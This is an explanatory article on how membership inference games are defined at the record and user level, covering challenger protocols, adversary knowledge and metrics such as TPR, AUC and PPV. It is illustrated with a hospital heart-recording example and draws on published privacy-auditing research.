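# Record-level and user-level membership inference games: definitions, challenger protocols and adversary access

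## What a membership inference game is and why the unit matters

A membership inference game is a formal test of whether someone with access to a trained model can tell what data it was trained on. One party trains the model and picks a piece of data that either was or wasn't in the training set. The other party receives that piece of data and some access to the model, and has to say whether the data was in the training set.

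Membership inference was studied before it was applied to machine learning. Medical studies often publish statistics about a case group, who have some condition, and a control group, who don't. The first membership attacks, in 2008, targeted this kind of data, according to *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who can tell that a person's DNA went into the case group's statistics learns that the person has the condition. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) extended membership inference to trained models. The attacker could only send inputs to the model and read its outputs (black-box access), but guessed membership correctly more than 70% of the time against a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records.

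Suppose a hospital trains a model on many heart recordings from each of 60 patients and offers the model to other clinics through an interface. In membership inference, each recording is called a record and each patient is called a user. Someone who holds one recording can ask whether the hospital trained on that recording and, separately, whether it trained on that patient's data.

A yes to the first question implies a yes to the second, since a patient whose recording went in has contributed data. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the hospital kept back a few of a patient's recordings to check the finished model. For one of those, the right answers are "no, not this recording" and "yes, this patient". (A no about the patient, on the other hand, settles the matter for every recording the patient ever made.)

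The two questions are the same when each person contributes exactly one record. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) explicitly assumes this for simplicity. The assumption is false for the hospital, so the standard game has to change.

### The basic experiment, line by line

Most later versions descend from a four-step experiment in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). The challenger runs the experiment, and the adversary guesses. The letter π stands for the population distribution, which consists of all the records the challenger might have collected and their relative frequencies.

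1. The challenger draws n records from π to make a training set S, and trains a model on S.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin to get a secret bit b, either 0 or 1.
3. If b = 0, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. If b = 1, the challenger draws a fresh z from π.
4. The adversary receives z, access to the model, n and π, and answers 0 or 1. The adversary wins if the answer equals b.

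Step 1 makes the hospital's whole training run part of the game. A different draw would have produced a different model, and the adversary's success is averaged over all possible draws.

Because step 2 uses a fair coin flip, an adversary who ignores the model and guesses will win half the time. That is the baseline, and a higher win rate needs an explanation other than guessing.

Step 3 produces the challenge z, which the adversary must judge. A fresh draw from π could already be in S, and the game still counts it as a non-member. Yeom and colleagues did this on purpose. If the challenger discarded such draws, the adversary could gain by working out which records were likely to be in S in the first place, which would reveal nothing about the model. Under their rule, z has the same distribution whichever way the coin falls. The rule also keeps the adversary's best possible success rate slightly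 below perfect, but this hardly matters when π is large.

Step 4 specifies what the adversary knows. Neither n nor π depends on the coin, and z alone carries no information about it, so the adversary can do better than guessing only by using the model.

Labeling members 0 is only a convention. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses 1 for members and requires the fresh draw to lie outside the training set. Anyone comparing formulas across papers has to check both points.

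Two competent people can test the claim "the model doesn't leak patient data" and reach opposite conclusions. One might give the adversary a recording from a patient the hospital has never seen, while the other might use a held-back recording from one of the 60 training patients. Both call the test membership inference, but the first may be far easier because recognising the patient is enough. A written game makes the difference explicit by specifying what is random, what the adversary knows and what counts as success. *SoK*, a survey of such games by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), takes this argument from cryptography, where researchers have long defined security this way. It identifies variants of the membership game in which small differences in detail can change what the game means and substantially alter the results.

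The four steps also don't account for the hospital's patients. Step 1 draws every record independently from one pool, but the hospital's recordings arrive in 60 bundles. Step 3 doesn't specify whose recording the fresh one should be, and published record-level games differ on this. The question about the patient requires a different challenge. For example, *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond* (Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues, 2021) gives the adversary a user's entire dataset.

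### How an adversary plays

The simplest strategy is the loss-threshold attack, which Yeom and colleagues analysed. A model's loss on a record measures how far its output is from the correct one, and training lowers the loss on records in the training set. So the adversary guesses that a record is a member if its loss is below a threshold.

Shokri and colleagues had introduced a more laborious approach. The adversary trains shadow models to imitate the target, using data it controls, so it knows which records each shadow model was trained on. It then trains a classifier on the shadow models' outputs to distinguish members from non-members, and applies that classifier to the target's outputs.

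Yeom and colleagues compared their threshold attack with published results for the shadow-model attack on three sets of small images, with as many members as non-members. Both attacks identified over 99% of members. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, 87.4% of the records that the threshold attack flagged were members, compared with more than 99% for the shadow-model attack. On handwritten digits, the figures were 50.5% for the threshold attack and 51.7% for the shadow-model attack, about what an adversary would get by calling every record a member. The threshold attack needed one query per record and the model's average training loss, while the shadow-model attack needed hundreds of extra models.

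### Counting right and wrong guesses

Suppose the hospital plays ten rounds of the record-level game, and the coin gives five members and five non-members. The model's losses (invented here) are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on the members, and 0.25, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 on the non-members. The adversary flags every recording whose loss is below a threshold.

| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Success rate | Advantage |
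|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the adversary flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the adversary flags by mistake. The success rate is the share of all rounds the adversary wins. With a fair coin it equals ½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR), and a line of algebra then gives the advantage in two equivalent forms:

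Advantage = 2 × success rate − 1 = TPR − FPR.

Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect adversary has an advantage of 1. Yeom and colleagues tied advantage to overfitting, which is when a model does better on its training data than on new data. If an adversary calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, the adversary's advantage equals the model's accuracy on training data minus its accuracy on new data. If the hospital's model labels 95% of its training recordings correctly and 85% of new ones, this crude attack has an advantage of 0.10. However, a small gap does not prove that a model is safe. Yeom and colleagues also built a training procedure that keeps the gap small but still reveals membership almost perfectly to an adversary who holds its secret keys.

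The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as a single number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does. In the example, the member has the lower loss in 19 of the 25 member and non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.76.

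These averages can mislead. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss-threshold attack on an image classifier and got a success rate of 60%, but only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the adversary should be most confident, were members. The attack was good at identifying non-members but could not reliably identify members. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low fixed false positive rate, such as 0.1%, at which this attack identified no members.

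The fair coin can also make the adversary look more effective than it would be in practice, because real members may be rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, judge attacks as if one candidate in ten were a member. At that rate, 1,000 recordings include 100 members. With the rates in the middle row of the table, the adversary flags 80 of them but also 180 of the 900 non-members, so fewer than a third of the accusations are true. Jebreel and colleagues ask for at least 95%, and they conclude that the attacks they reviewed are weak threats under realistic conditions. However, those attacks target single records, and an adversary who can pool a patient's recordings is in a stronger position.

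### The same model, two different answers

*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on a language model trained on the notes of some 46,000 hospital patients. A loss-based attack reached an AUC of 0.662 on single text samples. The same kind of attack on the same model reached 0.915 when it used all of a patient's notes to decide whether that patient was a member. The paper's own, stronger attack rose from 0.900 to 0.992. Each note carries only a weak signal of membership, and pooling many notes averages away much of the noise. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in forecasting models, where user-level attacks often detected members perfectly. A hospital that ran only the record-level game could therefore report modest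 leakage from a model that lets an attacker identify nearly every patient in its training data.

The opposite mistake is to treat evidence about related data as evidence about one record. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on news articles, many of which exist in several slightly different syndicated versions. They set the attack's threshold to allow 1% false positives on articles for which neither the article nor any near-copy was in the training set. At that threshold, the attack flagged 99.70% of absent articles as members when a near-copy was in the training set.

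How far that carries over to patients depends on how alike a patient's records are. When Liu and colleagues trained on paraphrases of articles, the error rate dropped to 10%, still above the 5% that the threshold was meant to allow. Two heart recordings made a year apart may be more like paraphrases. But Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, cut long heart recordings into ten-second windows that start every five seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their signal. If one window was used in training and its neighbour wasn't, an attack is quite likely to mistake the neighbour for a training record.

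Wang and colleagues conclude that inference about single windows is "neither realistic nor meaningful" and score only whole patients. That seems right for their purpose of determining whether a person took part, but it goes too far as a general rule, because some people who ask about membership need an answer about one record. Johansson and colleagues call the appropriate unit an open question, and the answer depends largely on who is running the game and why.

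Model owners run the game to audit their own models. They can play the challenger because they know the training set, and Carlini and colleagues describe membership inference as by far the most common technique for such audits. The hospital would mostly care about patients as the unit. It might also care whether detection harms them. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) fails a model only when the prompt that reveals membership also singles out an individual. Owners who delete data on request can also use the game to check that a model has lost what they removed. If the request concerned one recording, the record is the right unit.

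People outside the organization that trained a model may want to know whether it used their data. They can't randomly choose whether their data is included or retrain the model, so they have to rely on error rates measured by playing the game on other models. A publisher in a copyright dispute over one article needs a record-level answer, but near-copies of the article can make that answer unreliable. A patient who wants to know whether a hospital used any of their recordings needs only a user-level answer.

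Researchers use the game to test privacy guarantees, especially differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one user's whole contribution, can change the trained model. A guarantee for single recordings gives much weaker protection to a patient who supplied hundreds, so the researcher has to know which unit the guarantee covers before choosing a game to test it.

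## Writing the record-level game

To run the four-step experiment from Yeom and colleagues on single recordings, the hospital still has to decide which recording to test, whether to retrain the model between rounds, and where to get non-members. Each decision changes what a result is evidence for, even if the attack stays the same.

### Who chooses the recording

If the challenger chooses at random, as in the basic experiment, the result is an average over all recordings, which can hide how much the attack's success varies from person to person. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have a success rate of 50.05%, but only the first does real harm, all of it to a few people.

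A patient with a rare heart rhythm might be one of those few. To find out, the hospital can choose that patient's recording in advance and use it in every round, with the coin flip determining whether the model trains on it. The result measures the risk to that recording. Salem and colleagues call this individual-case privacy, as opposed to the average-case privacy that a random choice of recording measures.

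The hospital could also let the adversary choose the recording, which measures worst-case privacy. In the version that Salem and colleagues set out, the adversary knows the training algorithm, the population distribution and the number of training records, and chooses a recording without seeing the rest of the training set. A sensible adversary chooses an outlier, a recording so unusual that the model probably couldn't classify it correctly without having trained on it. If no adversary does well, no recording is badly exposed. But the rest of the training set is still random, so this is the risk to the most exposed recording in a typical dataset, and an unlucky dataset could expose it more.

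*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) takes a middle course. The challenger fixes a rule for selecting records and draws the challenge at random from the records that fit it. The hospital's rule might be "recordings unlike most others". The adversary's advantage under this rule, minus its advantage under purely random selection, measures how much targeting helps the adversary. The rule has to apply to both members and non-members. If the hospital drew its members from the unusual recordings and its non-members from the ordinary ones, an adversary could win by recognizing unusual recordings.

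### What stays the same between rounds

*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) sets out four games that differ mainly in what the challenger repeats from round to round. It describes this in terms of seeds, the starting numbers that determine what a random-number generator produces. A fresh seed gives a new random choice, while a fixed seed gives the same one again.

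The **average game** uses fresh seeds throughout, so each round has a new training set, a new model and a new challenge, as in the basic experiment. The result describes the hospital's training procedure in general.

In the **fixed-model game**, the challenger trains the model once, and only the challenge and the coin change between rounds. Auditors commonly use this game for a model that a company has already released as a service. The game needs only one target model, but the result might not hold for another. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, studied the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues, in which the adversary trains shadow models with and without a record, then checks which group's outputs on that record are closer to the target model's. When they repeated the whole procedure with new training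 runs, the list of images that LiRA flagged at a very low false positive rate changed a great deal.

In the **fixed-record game**, the challenger picks one record z and uses it in every round. In each round, it draws a new dataset D, trains one model on D and another on D plus z, and flips a coin to decide which model the adversary gets. The adversary knows z and must guess whether its model was trained on z. The game measures leakage about z, averaged over the random draws of D.

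In the **fixed-dataset game**, D stays the same too. The only things that vary are the coin and the randomness inside training, such as the model's starting weights. If the challenger picks the worst possible record and dataset, the game comes close to the definition of differential privacy, and researchers often use this version to audit private training algorithms.

When the record z is fixed, the challenger needs at least two models, one trained on z and one not, and the coin determines which is used. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) object to this in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, when presenting a stricter game described below. They argue that in reality the owner trains once, and membership is a property of the record, not of the model. That describes real attacks fairly, but an auditor who wants to know the risk to one named recording has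 no alternative to using more than one model, because each model supplies only a member or a non-member.

The fixed-record game can use the same batch of models for every record, which limits the extra training. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models, each on about half of the data, so that every record was in the training sets of exactly 128. The fixed-dataset game can't share models this way, because each record needs its own set of models trained on all the other records.

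The fixed-dataset game can still be worth running. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) trained a synthetic data generator on 1,000 people's census records. They measured each record's risk in both games and called it high-risk if the attack's AUC was above 0.8. Of the records that were high-risk in the fixed-dataset game, 94% looked low-risk in the fixed-record game. For a classifier trained on 10,000 photographs, the figure was 40%.

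Their explanation is that a record can be an outlier in one dataset and ordinary in another. A rare rhythm stands out if no other patient has it, but much less if ten do. Guépin and colleagues suspect that small datasets suffer most, which would be bad news for a hospital with 60 patients, though they didn't have the computing power to test this fully. Their results also suggest that a record's score in the fixed-record game is simply the average of its scores across datasets. So the lower score isn't a mistake. It is the right number for a hospital that hasn't yet collected its data, and the wrong one for a hospital about to release a model. (Readers should watch the vocabulary here. Guépin and colleagues use "average" for the game with a fixed record and varying datasets, whereas the average game of Ye and colleagues varies the record as well.)

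### Where the non-members come from

The most widely copied version of the game is the one in Carlini and colleagues. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) repeats it almost word for word and calls it canonical. It runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a training set D from the population distribution π and trains a model on D.
2. The challenger flips a coin to get the bit b. If b = 1, it picks a record from D at random. If b = 0, it draws a fresh record from π that is not in D.
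3. The challenger sends the record to the adversary, along with the record's correct label.
4. The adversary can query the model and can draw more records from π. It then outputs a guess.
5. The adversary wins if the guess equals b.

The label in step 3 might be the diagnosis that goes with a heart recording. The adversary needs it to work out the model's loss. (*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) has the challenger send a whole set of records at once.)

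Step 4 lets the adversary query the model but not inspect its weights, a distinction that Yeom and colleagues didn't make in their experiment. The adversary can also collect as many similar records as it likes, which it needs to train shadow models.

The other difference is that step 2 requires a non-member to lie outside D. Yeom and colleagues left this condition out so that an adversary couldn't gain by guessing which records were likely to be in D, and Salem and colleagues give an example of how large that gain can be.

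Suppose half of the files from the hospital's machines are an identical blank tracing, caused by a loose electrode. The other half are real recordings, with m possible recordings that each have probability 1/(2m). The adversary ignores the model and answers "member" if the challenge is the blank tracing and "non-member" otherwise.

- If b = 1, the challenge is a random record from D, which is blank half of the time. The true positive rate is 1/2.
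- If b = 0, the challenge can't be in D. It can be blank only if D contains no blank tracing at all, and with n training records the probability of that is 1/2ⁿ. The false positive rate is therefore less than 1/2ⁿ.

The adversary's advantage is greater than 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ. With only ten training records, that is more than 0.499, or a success rate of about 75%. The adversary would do just as well if the hospital's model gave the same output for every input, so the result does not measure leakage.

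Deleting the condition and drawing non-members from all of π, as Yeom and colleagues do, fixes the problem. The challenge is then blank half of the time for either outcome of the coin flip, and the adversary's advantage drops to exactly zero.

The drawback is the cap on the adversary's success mentioned earlier. Yeom and colleagues show that the highest possible advantage is 1 − μ, where μ is the probability that a fresh draw is already in the training set. With the blank tracings, μ is about 1/2 or more, so even an adversary with a complete list of the training data couldn't get an advantage much above 1/2. If no two recordings are identical, μ is practically zero and the two rules give the same results. Salem and colleagues therefore count this among the choices that usually matter less, despite their example.

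In practice the hospital doesn't have an endless supply of recordings. It has a finite store, and it can follow *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), where the challenger trains on part of a pool and takes non-members from the rest. This also excludes training records, but it is harmless if the pool has no duplicates and the challenger selects the training part uniformly at random. Every recording is then equally likely to turn up as a member or as a non-member. The hospital should therefore remove its blank tracings before it starts. (It also has to decide whether a patient's recordings can fall on both sides of the division, which is a separate problem.)

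### Adding a recording or swapping it

When the coin decides what the model trains on, the challenger must choose whether to replace a record that is left out. Without a replacement, the two possible training sets differ in size by one. The fixed-record game uses no replacement, and neither does *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), which adds the target record to a random dataset. Guépin and colleagues replace the missing record with another.

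For ordinary membership inference, the choice makes little difference. Training sets are large, and Salem and colleagues note that an adversary usually can't tell from a model how many records it was trained on. Yeom and colleagues' experiment is equivalent to a swap. Salem and colleagues rewrite it so that the challenger draws n − 1 records and two candidates, trains on the n − 1 records plus one of the candidates, and shows the adversary the same candidate whichever one it trained on. The adversary never learns what the other candidate was.

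The choice matters much more if the adversary knows both candidates. The adversary then has to decide which of the two records the model was trained on, which can be easier than deciding whether it was trained on one particular record. The two records can pull the model's weights in opposite directions, in which case swapping one for the other moves the weights twice as far as deleting either.

In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences for differential privacy. The strength of a differential privacy guarantee is measured by ε, and a smaller ε means less leakage. Most software calculates ε for adding or removing one record. A swap is one removal plus one addition, so the same training run may guarantee only 2ε against an adversary who knows both candidates. Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned an image model 2,500 times with differential privacy,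 half the time with a chosen record and half with a replacement designed to be easy to tell apart from it. The measured leakage could exceed the add-or-remove limit but stayed within the limit for swaps. When they trained models from scratch on shopping records, leakage exceeded the add-or-remove limit only when they tampered directly with the training updates, not when they used replacement records.

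A hospital that wants to hide whether a recording was in the training set can use a game that adds or removes the recording. If everyone knows that the patient took part, and the secret is which of two diagnoses was on the recording, the hospital needs a game that swaps one version of the recording for the other.

### When members are rare

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fair coin with a weighted coin that selects a member with probability p, so that members can be rare. In its example of a hospital during an epidemic, the members are the patients admitted with symptoms and the non-members are everyone else in the city, so p is far below one half.

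They judge the adversary by positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its accusations that are true. If γ is the number of non-members per member, which is (1 − p)/p, then

PPV = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR).

An attack that flags 99% of members and 1% of non-members has an advantage of 0.98, close to perfect. But with 100 non-members for every member, it flags about one non-member for each member it flags, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is about one half.

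Some attacks stay accurate even when members are rare. Jayaraman and colleagues built one that combines a record's loss with a test of whether small changes to the record raise that loss. On a model trained on shopping records, 98.0% of its accusations were true with equal numbers of members and non-members, and 97.5% were true with ten times as many non-members. That model was badly overfitted, though, with 100% accuracy on its training data and 71% on new data. Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA on image classifiers trained with standard precautions against overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, LiRA's average PPV was 90.93% when one candidate in ten was a member and 66.52% when one in a hundred was. Without the precautions, changing the share of members made little difference. How much the rarity of members protects people therefore depends heavily on how well the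 hospital prevented overfitting.

The hospital can get these numbers with a fair coin, because the true and false positive rates don't depend on p. It can measure both rates and put any plausible γ into the formula. If it does use a weighted coin, it shouldn't compare the success rate with one half, because when one candidate in a hundred is a member, an adversary who always answers "non-member" wins 99% of the time. Salem and colleagues give a general formula for advantage that allows for this: (success rate − G) / (1 − G), where G is the success rate without access to the model.

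### An adversary who knows every other recording

So far the adversary has known only what kind of data the hospital uses. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) describes a much stronger adversary, which has the model's weights, the training algorithm, every training record except one, and two candidates for the missing record. The challenger flips a coin to choose a candidate, trains the model on the known records plus that candidate, and asks the adversary which one it chose.

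If training involves no randomness, this adversary always wins by training a model with each candidate and checking which model matches the hospital's. It can do the same if training is random but the hospital has published its code with the random seed included. The game is informative only when training involves randomness that the adversary can't reproduce.

Humphries and colleagues consider this adversary too strong to reveal much about practical attacks, and few outsiders will hold all but one of a hospital's recordings. Balle and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic, but they use it because a defence that works against it also works against anyone weaker, since a weaker adversary is just one who ignores some of the information. Heavy leakage in this game doesn't show that a stranger could exploit it, and an insider may still succeed against a defence that does well in the average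 game.

Guépin and colleagues measured how much an attack on their census data improved when the adversary knew the other records. With the dataset fixed, this knowledge raised the attack's mean AUC from 0.601 to 0.792. When the datasets varied from round to round, the same kind of knowledge raised it only from 0.600 to 0.636. An auditor worried about insiders should therefore fix the dataset, because varying it would hide most of the risk.

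In the strongest version of the game, the adversary chooses the dataset and both candidate records. Salem and colleagues treat this version as differential privacy written as a game.

### Answers built into the adversary

In all of these definitions, an adversary is any procedure that takes the permitted inputs and outputs a guess, even if it ignores those inputs. Suppose the hospital fixes one recording, trains one model on data that includes it, and asks adversaries whether the recording was in the training set. A program that always prints "yes" wins every round without using the model, so any claim that no adversary can exceed some success rate below 100% is false.

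Salem and colleagues require that the fixed parts of a game never determine the correct answer. The challenger usually ensures this by flipping a new coin each round to decide whether the model trains on the fixed record. An adversary who chooses the record must do so without knowing the result of the flip.

The fixed-model game doesn't fully meet this requirement. It uses a fresh coin flip each time but always the same training set, so a program containing a copy of the training list could look up each recording and win almost every time. The hospital therefore can't use this game to limit how well every possible adversary could do. It can only report how well particular attacks did, and it has to make sure that whoever built them hadn't seen the list.

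Many researchers make a milder form of the same mistake by setting an attack's threshold using the target model's outputs on records whose membership they already know. When Jebreel and Sánchez did this at the strictest setting, LiRA produced no false positives, so its PPV was 100% however rare members were. The lower figures above come from thresholds set on shadow models, which are all a real outsider would have.

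The table below lists the variants. In every row the secret bit is random, and the training algorithm and population stay fixed.

| Game | What else is random | What else is fixed | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Training set, training run, challenge record | Nothing | How much does our training procedure leak about a typical recording? |
| Fixed model | Challenge record | Training set and model | How well do known attacks work on the model we released? |
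| Fixed record | Other training records, training run | Challenge record | How exposed would this recording be in a dataset like ours? |
| Fixed record and dataset | Training run | Challenge record and all other records | How exposed is this recording in the dataset we have? |
| Selection rule | Training set, training run, choice among records that fit the rule | The rule | Are unusual recordings more exposed than typical ones? |
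| Adversary-chosen record | Other training records, training run | Nothing; the adversary picks the record | How exposed is the most vulnerable recording in a typical dataset? |
| Weighted coin | Training set, training run, challenge record | Probability p of a member | If someone accuses us of using a recording, how likely are they to be right? |
| Known dataset | Training run | Two candidates and all other records, which the adversary knows | Could an insider with the rest of our data identify the last recording? |
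| Adversary-chosen dataset | Training run | Nothing; the adversary picks the dataset and both candidates | Does our training algorithm keep its differential privacy guarantee? |

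## Writing the user-level game when the adversary holds the user's records

In a user-level game, the adversary receives a set of recordings from one patient instead of a single recording, and the challenger flips a coin to decide whether to include that patient's data in training.

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, designed an audit to let people check whether a company had trained a model on their messages or comments without permission. The auditor feeds a person's own texts to the model, records how highly the model ranks each word that comes next, and passes the ranks to a classifier. On models trained on data from 300 users, the audit separated members from non-members without error when the auditor could send unlimited queries and see the ranking of the whole vocabulary. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks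 on Large Language Models*, credit it as the first user-level membership inference attack on generative text models.

Kandpal and colleagues call this user-level membership inference and reserve "user inference" for an adversary who holds only other samples from the same person. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (2022), however, uses "user-level" for an attacker who may have none of the training samples, so readers need to check what the adversary holds in each paper.

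### The game for one named user

Mahloujifar and colleagues add a distribution over users, written Q here, one level above the population distribution π. Each draw from Q gives a user u and the distribution π_u that u's records come from. In the hospital example, Q describes what kinds of patients the hospital sees, and π_u describes what patient u's heart recordings look like. The game has three parameters: Q, the number of users n, and the target user's dataset D*.

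1. The challenger flips a fair coin to get b.
2. The challenger draws n users from Q, with distributions π₁ to πₙ.
3. The challenger draws one dataset from each of the first n − 1 users.
4. If b = 0, D* takes the last place. If b = 1, the challenger draws a dataset from πₙ, and this other user's data takes the last place.
5. The adversary receives D* and whatever background information the game allows.
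6. The challenger trains a model on all n datasets.
7. The adversary queries the model adaptively, which means that it can see each output before choosing the next query.
8. The adversary outputs a guess and wins if the guess equals b.

As in Yeom and colleagues' experiment, 0 stands for a member. The background information in step 5 might be samples from Q or from a similar distribution. For example, Mahloujifar and colleagues used shadow models trained on one company's emails to attack models trained on another's.

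Step 4 is a swap, so the model always trains on n users, though the number of recordings may vary. A hospital with only 60 patients would need a 61st to swap in. *DeSIA* (2025), which deals with published statistics instead of trained models, avoids this with a version in which the challenger starts from a fixed dataset and removes either the target user or some other user. The hospital would then train every model on 59 of its 60 patients. The other patients would hardly change from round to round, so the result would apply to the hospital's actual dataset, not to datasets like it.

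Since D* is a setting of the game, the success rate over many rounds measures the risk to one named user. Salem and colleagues therefore class this game as one with an externally provided challenge. In their experiments on word embeddings, Mahloujifar and colleagues chose ten target datasets and played five rounds with each. The fifty rounds together give a reasonable average across targets, but five rounds give only a rough estimate for any one target. If an adversary's true success rate against a patient is 70%, an estimate from five rounds has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. A hundred rounds reduce the standard error to below five points.

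### A cheaper protocol for all users

The hospital could find the average risk to its patients by playing the named-user game with each of them in turn, but every patient would need a separate batch of models. Mahloujifar and colleagues give a cheaper protocol, similar to what Song and Shmatikov had done:

1. The challenger draws one dataset from each of n users, where n is even, and keeps these datasets throughout.
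2. The challenger picks a random half of the users and trains a model on their data.
3. For each of the n users, the adversary receives that user's dataset, queries the model and guesses whether the user was in the chosen half.
4. The challenger records the share of correct guesses.
5. The challenger repeats steps 2 to 4 several times and averages the shares.

Every model now tests all users at once. For 60 patients, the number of target models, excluding any shadow models, is as follows.

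| Guesses per patient | Named-user game, one patient | Named-user game, all 60 patients | Half-split protocol, all 60 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 300 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 6,000 | 100 |

For a large model, the number of imitations needed decides whether anyone can run the audit. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) puts the training time for one imitation of a 1.5-billion-parameter image generator at more than 1,500 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, 300 models would take over 450,000 hours and five would take about 7,500.

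Mahloujifar and colleagues used the half-split protocol on a model that predicts the next word of an email, with 100 users and five repetitions. Their adversary searches D* for revealing pairs of neighbouring words. It then gives the model a sentence from D*, cut off after the first word of a pair, and checks whether the model's top prediction is the second word. If this happens even once, the adversary answers "member". It was right 70.8% of the time. It flagged 82% of members, and its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 40% of non-members, for an advantage of roughly 0.42.

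That figure is an average over users, so a few people could be much more exposed than it suggests. The protocol as written discards the results for individual patients, but the hospital can keep them. With 100 models, each patient is in the training data for about 50, so the hospital can keep a separate tally for each patient and estimate individual risks without training more models.

The half-split protocol probably overstates the hospital's risk somewhat, because it trains each model on 30 patients' records, while the model the hospital plans to release is trained on 60 patients' records. Smaller groups tend to be more exposed. When Song and Shmatikov audited word-prediction models with fewer than 1,000 users, every measure of success was at least 0.95. With 4,000 users, more than a fifth of the accusations were false. The named-user game avoids this problem because it trains its models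 on the full number of patients.

The hospital should also show the adversary one patient's data at a time. An adversary who had all 60 collections and knew that exactly 30 were used in training could rank the patients and flag the top 30, which a real outsider usually couldn't do.

### Users with one record each

If every patient contributes one recording and all patients share the distribution π, the named-user game becomes the record-level game. Steps 2 and 3 then amount to drawing n − 1 recordings from π. The target dataset D* is a single recording, z₀. To average over targets, the challenger draws a new z₀ from π in each round. Step 4 adds either z₀ or a fresh recording, z₁, to the training set, and the adversary sees z₀ in both cases.

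Apart from the restriction to queries, this is the swap form of Yeom and colleagues' experiment. Mahloujifar and colleagues note in a footnote that the two are equivalent, provided that each target gets only one round. If z₀ stays the same in every round, this becomes a fixed-record game with a replacement.

The assumption that all patients share one distribution is needed only when the same patients take part in every round. If the challenger draws new patients each round and takes one recording from each, the recordings are independent draws from π even if patients' distributions differ, because π is the mixture of all patients' recordings.

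When users share a distribution and each has several records, the records in a block have nothing in common except that they enter training together. Mahloujifar and colleagues' word-embedding experiments had this setup, since each "user" was a set of emails picked at random from one large collection. The results therefore show how much the size of the block helps an adversary, but not how much a person's style does. The attack could succeed even when the target's dataset was a single email, and it improved as the dataset grew.

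### Is the user-level game easier?

Salem and colleagues say the user-level game is easier than the record-level game because the adversary has to detect an entire group of records instead of one. They call this group privacy, a term from differential privacy. They don't prove the claim, since their theorems relate five basic games and the user-level game isn't among them. But they define what a proof would have to show. Game A is at most as hard as game B if there is a fixed c, not much below 1, such that for every adversary against B, some adversary against A has at least c times its advantage.

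A proof with c = 1 is possible for games like those in Johansson and colleagues, where some users are in training and others are entirely absent. In the record-level game, the challenge is a random recording from either a training patient or an absent patient. In the user-level game, it is every recording the hospital has from one such patient. Suppose that the hospital trained on all of its training patients' recordings and that every patient has the same number of recordings. The user-level adversary can then pick one recording at random from the challenge and run any record-level attack on it. That recording has the same distribution as a record-level challenge, so the attack has the same advantage in both games. The user-level game is therefore at least as easy, and the other recordings may make it easier.

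In practice, having more of the user's records helps the adversary a good deal. Mahloujifar and colleagues attacked a spam filter that returned only "spam" or "not spam". Their attack was 77% accurate when the target's dataset had 10 sentences, 84% with 100 and 91% with 1,000.

The proof requires the adversary to hold more than one training recording. If the hospital trained on all 100 of a patient's recordings but the adversary has just one, the user-level game is the same as the record-level game. It can be harder than a record-level game about a particular recording. Suppose the model has memorized one outlier among the 100, while the other 99 leave almost no trace in it. A record-level adversary who receives the outlier will win, but a user-level adversary who holds ten of the 100 at random has only a 10% chance of holding the outlier.

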